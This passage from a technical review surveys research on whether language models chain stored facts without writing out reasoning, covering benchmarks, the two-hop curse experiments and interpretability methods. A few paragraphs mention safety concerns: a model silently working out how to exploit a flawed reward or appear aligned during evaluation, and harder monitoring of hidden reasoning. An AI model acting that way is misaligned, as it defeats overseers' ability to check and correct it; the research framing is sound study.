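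| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Each percentage here is the share of right answers in repeated tries at a single question. With 50 tries per question, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall to 20% could not. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so Astra probably did poorly on the last question because of the length of the chain.

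Even here, a model could take a shortcut by ignoring the rivers and going straight from "inventor" and "airport" to the surname, since few national capitals have an airport named after an inventor. But if Astra had mainly done this, the extra steps shouldn't have hurt its performance so much. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps on some questions but thinks this unlikely for most.

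Astra did better on another chain, which asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain in sake. It was right in all 20 tries, and in all 20 again when the prompt described sake only as the national drink of the country with a red disc on its white flag. Sol got none right on the first version and one on the second. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, although neither model could solve one of them, a cipher puzzle.

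Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when one or more of the facts are somewhat rare, and Sol's at two to three. These estimates are loose because he used a small number of hand-picked questions, gave no error bars, and suspects that the hop counts on his charts are off by one. It is also unclear what should qualify as a hop, since counting the letters of a surname is more like calculating than recalling a fact.

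The time-horizon study includes a task called n-hop lookup, on which GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, with no errors even at ten hops. The study groups this task with abstract reasoning, and the prompt probably supplies the links. If so, the result doesn't show that Astra can chain ten facts from memory. The study also estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But according to Subramani, people who know the facts need less than 2 minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong, so multi-hop recall seems to be one of its weaker skills.

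### What Astra's architecture does and does not explain

OpenAI has said little about how Astra works. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Pachocki promised more details later and that the company's researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The researchers' statement comes close to confirming that Astra loops. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, also thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement about depth equally well. He attributes Astra's strength mainly to better training methods and data.

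Subramani hypothesizes that looping is unusually good for multi-hop recall, even if it adds little depth. A loop would give the model another chance to use the facts in its early layers after it has found the bridge entity. It would also carry back a whole vector, which can hold much more information than the single token a chain of thought passes on at each step.

This is plausible, but the comparison with Sol can't establish it, because the new model also differs from Sol in its training and probably in much else. Isolating the effect of looping would require comparing models that differ only in looping. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak explains a related change differently. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that he attributes the greater difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning to greater intelligence rather than to the architecture. Subramani replies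 that intelligence is not a mechanism, and that something specific must allow the model to retrieve and combine more facts before it answers.

A model's depth is a poor guide to how many steps it can do without writing them down. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which models do a long series of small calculations given in the prompt and answer with only the final number. Astra managed about four times as many steps as Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to half. The author found that Astra could sometimes predict the result with statistical tricks, but on stricter versions of the test that defeat the most obvious tricks, its lead over all the other models was still about threefold.

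### The same kind of chain in memory and in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between stored facts and facts in the prompt. The researchers built chains of one to six hops from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using 30 relations that have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, or if one entity's name gave away a later one. They then tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on the remaining 200 chains of each length, with reasoning switched off.

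The memory test used only chains for which a model could answer every hop as a separate question. The models still correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions, at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, and 2 to 6% of those with six.

To test the models on facts stated in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name so that stored knowledge couldn't help. They also mixed in sixteen decoy chains with the same relations, so the model had to start from the right entity and follow the links. All three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions, but here too the models struggled with longer chains. Kimi, the best of them, fell from 99% at three hops to 81%, 58% and 29% at four, five and six. With each added hop it kept 82%, then 72%, then 50% of its previous score. As with Gemini 3 Pro, the losses grow with the length of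 the chain, as one would expect if the network were running out of layers.

The gap between answering from memory and answering from facts in the prompt is consistent with what chaining lookups requires, since attention can pick out the bridge entity cleanly only if the prompt contains it.

The models did best when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, with real chains as decoys. They scored 36 to 71% at six hops, compared with 4 to 29% when the names were invented. Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models using the prompt and their stored knowledge together. But the prompt also contains the answer along with about sixteen alternatives, so a model might just pick the one it most strongly associates with the first entity.

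Putting the links in the prompt doesn't always make two hops easy. In a second experiment, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes and asked for a node exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were almost always right when asked for a direct neighbour, but only 9 to 40% of the time when asked for a node two steps away. Twelve other models followed the same pattern. About eight nodes are two steps from the start, so a random guess would be right about 15% of the time. The task is harder than following a chain of facts because the connections run in both directions, each node has about three of them, and the model has to check that there is no shorter path.

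Small models can fail on much simpler questions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In one test, the models were given the birth years of three people and told, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. They then had to give the birth year of one person from the second group. The prompt was about 100 tokens long. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and almost every model scored within 5 percentage points of that, though all of them could repeat a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

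Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on 1 trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%. A model that ruled out one of the three years and guessed between the other two would get the same score. Most of the advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. Other wordings, and other attributes such as cities or colleges, gave similar results, so the difficulty here is not specific to years.

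### Why the scores disagree

The models Detkov and colleagues tested answered two-hop questions perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, while Allen-Zhu's were close to guessing. Size is probably a large part of the reason, since DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron have far more than 8 billion parameters. They have also been post-trained, meaning trained further to follow instructions and reason, whereas Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pretraining. The benefit of size is less clear when models must recall the facts from memory. In SOCRATES, GPT-4o scored only 6.7 points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

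The choice of facts can matter more than the choice of model, as the gap between countries and years shows. On a subset of the n-hop test's two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to 1. Gemini's drop may be a quirk of the set-up, but the tentative explanation given with the results for the narrower lead is that Gemini is better at recalling little-known facts about award winners, which are common in the full test.

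The tests also differ in which questions they count. SOCRATES and *ImplicitHop* leave out questions for which a model doesn't know the single facts. The n-hop test counts every question, and its author checked the single facts only with Opus 4.5, so some of GPT-4's failures may be gaps in its knowledge rather than failures to compose. *ImplicitHop* may instead overstate how well models compose facts, because its screen looks for direct links in Wikidata and not for documents that mention the first entity and the answer together. A film and its director's birth year could pass this screen even if they appear together on many web pages, so some of the 37 to 64% may come from shortcuts.

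Prompts can change a score by 10 to 20 points. Without worked examples, repeating the question five times raised Opus 4.5's score on the sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%. SOCRATES used neither worked examples nor filler tokens, so it may understate what the models of 2024 could do. But prompting alone doesn't explain the progress since GPT-4. The n-hop test reports each model's best result from filler, repeats and the plain question, and GPT-4 still scored only 9.7%.

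Models do clearly better with the facts in the prompt when the same model answers the same kind of question both ways, a comparison in which differences in size and prompting matter less. Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions from memory. When the prompt included a table of possible answers for each hop and repeated the material, it answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. The model can evidently follow a chain of that length in one forward pass, so its trouble with stored facts must be in retrieving them from the weights in the right order. Facts that a model has only recently learned through fine-tuning are even harder to combine.

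## Why do newly taught facts often fail to combine?

If a model learns two new facts from separate documents, it may be completely unable to combine them without writing out the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) named this failure in *The Two-Hop Curse*, a title that echoes the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. They retitled the paper a year later, after finding that a model can sometimes combine a new fact with one it knows from pretraining, so any explanation of the failure has to allow for this exception.

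### The experiment with fictional couples

The researchers invented 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. To teach the model to compose facts, the training data for 450 triplets included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote every question and answer in 30 phrasings, which made 68,580 training examples.

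The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this material. All four models learned the single facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions with a chain of thought, but were at chance when they had to answer directly. Llama's direct answers were just as bad when the researchers left the 450 worked two-hop examples out of the training data.

Accuracy can hide partial success, since a model that always ranked the right city second would score zero. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer. Throughout training, Llama and Qwen had almost the same loss on the right cities as on cities shuffled at random among the questions.

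The loss helps to distinguish between two possible faults in a lookup-table memory. If the second lookup worked but was noisy, the right answer would usually rank near the top, and the loss would be better than chance. If the first lookup's result could not serve as a key, because nothing converted it from a value code, the right answer would have no advantage, as the researchers found. But the loss would also be at chance if the second fact were stored in too early a layer, or if the first lookup never happened. The researchers tested both of these alternatives.

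### Two repairs that failed

If each fact were stored in a random layer, the second fact of a triplet would be in a later layer than the first about half the time, and the model should answer about half the questions. If some facts were stored in several layers, it should answer more. Layer order alone therefore can't explain a score at chance. This conclusion depends on the two facts being stored independently of each other. If fine-tuning wrote all the facts into the same few layers, far fewer than half of the pairs might be in the right order.

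Balesni and colleagues also tested layer order directly by choosing where Llama stored the facts. They trained it on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on the two-hop examples while updating all layers. They ran the three stages twice to keep the model from forgetting earlier material. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but remained close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the single facts.

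The other repair was meant to make the model find the bridge by adding a training objective at the tenth of Llama's 32 layers. The objective applied to the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "gine" in "the singer of the song Imagine". In one version, called the logit lens, the vector at that point was trained to predict the bridge's name when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. In the other, called the embed lens, it was trained to resemble the embedding of the bridge's name.

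Neither version improved the direct answers. The model met the extra objective perfectly on the training questions but very poorly on the test questions. It had apparently memorised which vector to form for each phrase in the training data, without learning to find the bridge for other people. Because the model never represented the bridge properly on the test questions, the experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped. The researchers also point out that their objective rewarded the model for representing the bridge but did nothing to make later layers use it.

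### When new facts do combine

Llama scored above chance when each training document stated both facts, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Adding a few remarks about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts barely changed accuracy. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding ten couples reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed somewhat better than chance.

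This is weak evidence of composition. A document that contains both names allows the model to link Russ directly to Showing. Even with three other couples in the document, a model that had learned only which names occur together could beat chance by guessing among four cities instead of all the cities in the test. Llama's success with both facts in the prompt is also weak evidence.

The researchers got a more convincing result by combining new facts with old ones. They made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, without any two-hop examples, and then asked questions such as when Nadia's favourite language was released. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of questions that asked about the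 real things by name. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly, and it can't have done so from a memorised link between the person and the answer, because the people are fictional.

Some of the 20% comes from guessing, though. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran an 18-set version of the benchmark with 1,380 two-hop questions and a different fine-tuning method. Llama answered 8% of the questions correctly before it had learned anything about the fictional people and 17% afterwards. It answered 67% correctly when the question named the real thing. Learning the new facts therefore raised its accuracy by 9 percentage points out of a possible 59. The loss in the original experiment was also clearly better than chance, so the effect is real but small.

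### From a curse to a set of lessons

In the 2024 version of the paper, the authors concluded that language models lack a general ability to do multi-hop reasoning without writing it out, and suggested that this could be a fundamental limitation. As further evidence, they tested nine models from the Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT families on real facts. The models failed every question in more than half of the categories. The authors guessed that the models succeeded in other categories because the relevant facts had appeared together in pretraining. They also thought the limitation might be good for safety, since an AI agent that couldn't plan silently would be less able to pursue hidden goals.

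The 2025 version, retitled Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning, still reports that models fail to combine two new facts. But the authors withdrew the claim of a general inability and now describe models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, though they don't know how the ability changes with model size. They also dropped the safety conclusion and moved the test on real facts to an appendix. Their main lesson is that, in experiments, shortcuts can make models look better at composition than they are, while artificial training can make them look worse.

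They also caution against treating two-hop questions as a stand-in for hidden reasoning in general, and recommend testing directly whether AI agents can carry out harmful tasks without a chain of thought. Safety researchers worry, for example, that a model could work out how to exploit a flawed reward in training or how to appear aligned during an evaluation. The model may find most of the facts it needs for this in its prompt, or may store them more accessibly than trivia.

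### A bridge that the second lookup cannot read

Both versions of the paper give the same tentative explanation. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to form a vector that makes "Hay" the next token. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to the vector it forms from the input "Hay". Nothing in the training makes these two vectors alike, and Lin and colleagues likewise argue that a network can fit the two kinds of fact with separate features. In the lookup-table model's terms, the network has no way to convert the value code into a key code.

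The experiment with real entities seems to contradict this. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer "Scala" to a question about Nadia, but never trains it to use that answer to look anything up. The authors' explanation implies that the vector for this answer should be useless for finding Scala's release year, yet the model sometimes finds it. They say this result surprised them and leave it for future work.

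Shi tested the explanation by examining and replacing the bridge vector. He or she taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters false facts about real subjects, such as that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, one fine-tuned model answered "Latvia". The models could state the new facts at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only 30% of 213 two-hop questions. They had correctly answered 51 to 54% when the questions relied on the true facts.

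Shi then took the vector that the original model forms when it reads "This is about Latvia" and inserted it in the middle layers, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from less than 30% to about 55%. Inserting the vector of the old country, or of something unrelated, gave at most 20%. So the second lookup still worked after fine-tuning, but it was getting the wrong key. Late in the network, where the second hop finishes reading the bridge, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, compared with 23% before fine-tuning.

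This evidence suggests that the mismatch is a matter of degree, which would explain why a new fact sometimes combines with an old one. In some questions, the bridge vector resembled the new entity through most of the relevant layers, even though the models weren't trained for this. The models correctly answered 36 to 45% of those questions, compared with 14 to 24% of the rest.

To repair the mismatch, Shi added a training objective that pulls the bridge phrase's vector towards the vector the original model forms when it reads the entity's name. On the benchmark with fictional people and real things, this worked much better than the two objectives that Balesni and colleagues had tried:

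| Llama 3 8B on 1,380 two-hop questions | Direct answers right |
|---|---|
| Before learning the new facts | 8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% |
| With the embed lens | 17% |
| With the logit lens | 22% |
| With Shi's objective | 49% |
| Question names the real thing | 67% |

The lens objectives may therefore have failed partly because they had the wrong targets. The logit lens objective trains a vector to produce the bridge's name, and the embed lens objective trains it to resemble the name before the network has processed it. The second lookup seems to require the vector that the network forms in its middle layers after processing the name. Shi's method has the advantage of training on phrases that describe the bridge for the same people who appear in the test, but the lens objectives were applied to the same phrases in this comparison and gained little.

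Facts learned in pretraining have the same weakness to a lesser extent. Shi took two-hop questions for which Qwen2.5 already knew both facts and retrained the model on the first fact. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% with the new objective, but fell to 57% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences.

The two-hop questions in these tests used a bridge entity and a second fact that the model had already learned. If the second fact is also new, there may be a further problem in the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers of their models built the bridge correctly even when composition failed. The upper layers had learned the individual facts about the bridge mainly as a way to produce outputs, and could not use them in reasoning.

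### Machinery built in pretraining

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose that a model can combine a new fact with an old one because pretraining builds components for using stored facts, and that these components can work on a new fact if fine-tuning stores it in the right layers. For example, a model that has just learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo might be asked which language people speak in his city. Fine-tuning has stored the link from John Doe to Tokyo in what the paper calls informative components. Upstream components, already built in pretraining, turn the words of the question into a query for this link. Downstream components then take "Tokyo" and supply "Japanese".

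They tested this on OLMo 7B with 20 invented people and 20 real cities. In one dataset, the new fact was the first hop, as in the Tokyo example. In the other, it was the second hop. For example, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The researchers measured how highly the model ranked the right answer among 20 options. The best possible rank is 0, and guessing gives an average of 9.5. They repeated the fine-tuning with some of the model's 32 layers frozen:

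| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Average rank, new fact as first hop | Average rank, new fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The model learned the single facts perfectly unless all layers were frozen. A model can therefore recall a fact reliably and still be unable to use it as the first or second hop, because the fact is in the wrong layers for that hop. When no layers were frozen, fine-tuning stored facts in both the earlier and later layers, but more in the earlier ones.

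These results suggest a problem with the layer-order experiment on the fictional couples. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama the birthplaces in layers 12 to 24 and kept the last eight layers frozen. In OLMo, a new fact has to be in those last eight layers to work well as a second hop. If Llama is similar, the birthplaces were in later layers than the marriages, as intended, but not late enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also failed after ordinary fine-tuning, which could change every layer.

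Feng and colleagues think the machinery forms when a model reads a consequence of a fact it already knows, because using the stored fact then helps it predict the text. To test this, they secretly paired each city with an animal and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, and then taught it only the dax sentences for 20 others. The model was much better at inferring the new people's animals when the first stage had presented the dax sentences before the wug sentences, or mixed the two, than when it had presented the wug sentences first, although it had learned the training sentences in every case. It still generalised slightly with the wug sentences first, and the researchers do not know why.

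They could also transfer what the model had learned. They trained a copy of the model on different pairings of people and cities, then added the weight changes the original model underwent while learning the wug sentences. The copy's average rank for the animals implied by its own pairings improved from 9.1 to 1.1. Adding the changes from a model that had learned the wug sentences without the dax sentences improved the rank only to 8.4.

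The links between cities and animals were new too, so a model can evidently combine two newly taught links in some conditions. But no sentence stated these links on their own, so the model had to learn them from completed inferences about other people, about four per city. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the spouses in the held-out couples appeared in no two-hop training example. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports that transformers trained on synthetic questions could use a fact as the first or second hop only if they had seen it in that position in a two-hop question.

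Pretrained models seem to depend less on training examples that use a fact in an inference, at least for the first hop. Pretraining text may well contain sentences that use Scala's release year as the second step of an inference, but Llama's training data contained no inference that began with Nadia's favourite language.

Some pretrained facts may also be easier to build on than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" facts, which a model can only recall. How easily a linear function could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact was active than how well the model recalled it. The inferences in that work follow statistical rules rather than chains of two facts, so the finding may not apply to two-hop questions. But it could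 help explain why Llama's scores on the questions about fictional people and real things varied so much between categories.

Training details also matter. OLMo learned the new facts roughly equally well at two learning rates (the size of each training step), but at the higher rate it was much worse at combining them with old facts. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 showed the same effects, but more weakly and only with suitable settings. Balesni and colleagues used a learning rate about 13 times as high for the fictional couples as for the fictional people and real things. However, they report from preliminary tests that this difference does not explain why one experiment failed and the other succeeded, and neither does the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases.

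The two experiments also differ in how familiar the bridge is. Llama's training text mentioned Hay, as a person, only as Russ's spouse and as someone born in Showing. Scala and Tokyo appear throughout the pretraining text, both as answers and as subjects, so the model had many chances to learn one representation for both roles. To test which difference matters, researchers could teach a model two new facts about a familiar bridge in separate documents, for example that Nadia lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo's mayor is a fictional Owen Foster. If the model could then name the mayor of Nadia's city, the unfamiliar bridge would be the likely reason for the failure with the fictional couples. If it couldn't, a familiar bridge would not be enough, and at least one of the facts might have to come from pretraining.

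## Where inside a trained model do the first and second lookups happen?

Researchers often find the bridge entity in the lower or middle layers of pretrained models, usually before the final answer appears, which suggests two lookups in sequence. For a few kinds of question, they have also changed the bridge entity inside the model and seen the answer change with it. For most kinds, they have shown only that the bridge entity is present, and a model can form it without using it.

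### Reading a vector and replacing it

The simplest way to read a hidden vector is the logit lens, which Balesni and colleagues turned into a training objective. The lens takes a vector from an earlier layer, applies the usual rescaling and then the unembedding matrix, and so scores every token as if the network had stopped there. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a researcher could apply the lens to the vector at "Imagine" after each layer and note where "John" starts to score highly.

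A high score shows that the vector lies partly in the direction the network uses to output "John". It doesn't show that any later layer uses that direction, and it doesn't distinguish Lennon from any other John. A low score is weak evidence that Lennon is absent, since an early layer may represent him in a different format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift, and reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo.

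A newer method, Patchscopes, uses the model to describe the vector in words. The researcher writes a second prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, then copies the vector into the placeholder's position. The model may then write about John Lennon. Patchscopes can reveal whole names, and it works in early layers where the logit lens shows nothing. However, the copied vector passes through further layers in the second run, and those layers could look up Lennon from a vector that only encoded "performer of Imagine".

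Neither method tests whether the model uses the vector. Researchers test this with activation patching, in which they save a vector from one run and insert it at the same place in another. Suppose they take the vector at the end of "The spouse of the performer of Halo" and insert it at the end of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", and the answer changes from Yoko Ono to Jay-Z. This shows that the vector affects the answer, but it may have carried "Beyoncé", "Halo" or "Jay-Z", and only "Beyoncé" would show that the model uses a bridge. If the answer still changed to Jay-Z with a vector from a question about the birthplace of Halo's performer, that would rule out "Jay-Z". Taking the vector from a sentence that names Beyoncé and no song, as Shi did with Latvia, would also rule out "Halo".

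### Strong signs of the first hop, weaker signs of the second

In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for both hops in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. To test the first hop, they used the logit lens to compare, for example, the score for "Stevie" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" with its score at the end of "the singer of 'Thriller'". The correct description gave the higher score in 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, where chance is 50%.

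To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues shifted the vector slightly in the direction that raises the bridge's score. They checked whether this moved the model's prediction for the two-hop prompt closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the larger model was better at identifying the bridge but no better at using it. Yang and colleagues thought this might explain why the compositionality gap had not shrunk with size in the GPT-3 family. The gap did shrink in the newer Llama 3 family, from 72% in the smallest model that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested to 39% in the largest.

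All these percentages come from the layer with the strongest result and count only the direction of a change, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Some of the first-hop evidence is also unrelated to the second hop. In the smallest model, the 71% comes from the last layer, where the vector at the song title can no longer influence the end of the prompt. The model could also favour "Stevie" there because a text that mentions "the singer of 'Superstition'" may well name him next.

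The two signs occurred together in at most 46% of the smallest model's prompts. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in up to 45% (0.71 × 0.64), so the 46% is almost no evidence that one hop feeds the other. The results were much stronger for some types of fact. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a certain national anthem, the first-hop sign appeared in 92 to 100% of prompts and the second-hop sign in 82 to 89%. Countries were also by far the easiest bridges in SOCRATES.

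### Sending a late vector back to an early layer

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find where each entity first appears in six Llama and Pythia models. For questions the models answered correctly, the researchers found the bridge at the end of the song title in 46 to 75% of cases and the final answer at the end of the prompt in 71 to 86%. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer at layer 13 or 14.

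The researchers also blocked attention from the title to the end of the prompt, seven layers at a time. In 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions, either this changed the answer or a decoding method found the bridge at the end of the prompt. But blocking alone can't show that the model took two steps, because a memorised link from Imagine to Yoko Ono would also require information to move from the title to the end of the prompt.

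Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures occur because the model finds the bridge only above the layers that hold the second fact. To test this, they invented back-patching. They ran a question, saved the vector from a later layer (for example, layer 20), ran the same question again, and inserted the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer, such as layer 5. The lower layers could then work on a vector that might already contain the bridge. The method adds no new information, and the researcher doesn't need to know what the bridge is.

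They tried this on questions that a model had failed although it knew both facts:

| Model (number of layers) | Layer where the bridge appears, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Failures repaired at the title | Failures repaired at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
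| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The share of repaired failures, 32 to 66%, is an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs. With so many attempts, some disturbed runs may give the right answer by chance.

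A late bridge doesn't reliably distinguish failed questions from successful ones, despite the paper's title, Hopping Too Late. In four of the models, the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, mostly by one or two layers. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, and one of those, Pythia 6.9B, also had the highest share of repairs. A model could still run out of useful layers on a particular question.

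Back-patching may also help for different reasons at the two positions. In Llama 2 13B, the vectors that worked best at the title came from low layers, where the first lookup takes place, so the extra pass may have given the model another chance to retrieve the bridge. At the end of the prompt, the best vectors came from upper layers and were patched into lower ones, as one would expect if the lower layers held a fact that the upper layers lacked.

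### Texas between Dallas and Austin

The strongest evidence that a commercial model uses an intermediate answer, or bridge, comes from a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of the network influence one another on one prompt.

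To draw such a graph, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* calls this substitute a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the MLPs with "features", units that are mostly inactive and often stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Haiku's substitute had 30 million features. The researchers then run the prompt, copy the attention patterns from the real model, and add correction terms for the substitute's errors. They calculate how strongly each active feature drives the later ones, drop the weak connections, and group related features by hand.

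In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it only suggests how Haiku itself works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, and the inserted features represented the state rather than its capital, so the later layers must have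 used California to look up Sacramento. This is a second lookup, and its query is a bridge that the prompt doesn't state.

The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes when the model runs without intervention. The researchers suppressed features by pushing them well below zero, beyond their normal range, which may have made the two-step route look more dominant than it is. When they replaced Texas with something other than a US state, they sometimes had to insert the new features more strongly, so the second lookup may work less well for unfamiliar kinds of query. The graph also doesn't show why attention moves information about Texas to the end of the prompt, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

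Dallas is not a typical case either. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for the Dallas and Oakland questions, among others, and found a similar division between layers. Early features, at layer 6 on average, often carried over when the city changed, while features that promote a particular output word were at about layer 16. But these questions are also about cities and states, where models do best.

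### Answers that appear before their bridges

If a model resolves each hop in turn, the final answer should appear last. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, checked this with Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops. They used GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, and looked at questions for which a model answered both the full question and every single hop correctly. These are the average layers at which entities first appeared in Llama 3:

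| Number of hops | First bridge, at the end of the subject's name | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge appears before the answer, as expected, but in four-hop questions the answer appears before the first bridge. At the end of four-hop questions, the entities appear in reverse order, with the answer at layer 4 and the first bridge at layer 19. GPT-J shows a milder reversal there. Its answers to four-hop questions still appear later, on average, than the first bridge does at the subject (layer 9.5 versus layer 5.4).

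A model can't have used a bridge it finds in layer 6 to reach an answer in layer 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers use all the words of the question to recall many likely entities at once, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. They compare the early recall to intuition. The wording of a question can narrow the options, since a question that asks for a continent or an official language has few possible answers. Some answers may also appear early by accident, because Patchscopes gives noisy results in shallow layers. But after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspect results, the four-hop answers still came first in Llama 3.

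One experiment tested whether the early recall matters by replacing individual vectors with vectors from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing shallow vectors near the end of the question lowered the right answer's probability more than replacing those at the subject did. In Llama 3, replacing the vectors near the end had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. So in Llama 3, which shows the clearest inversion, the early answer seems to contribute little to the final one.

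The inversion shows that entities can become readable in a different order from the one in which a model computes them. So the finding that bridges appear before answers in two-hop questions is only weak evidence of two lookups in sequence. The sequential account may still be right for those questions, and the inversion doesn't prove that Llama 3 skips the intermediate hops.

### Upper layers that treat the bridge as an answer

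A model can also find the bridge early enough and still not use it. Zhang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Each two-hop question had three tokens, an entity and two relations. By layer 5, the researchers could read the bridge at the first relation with the logit lens, yet the models always failed if the second fact had never been part of a two-hop training example.

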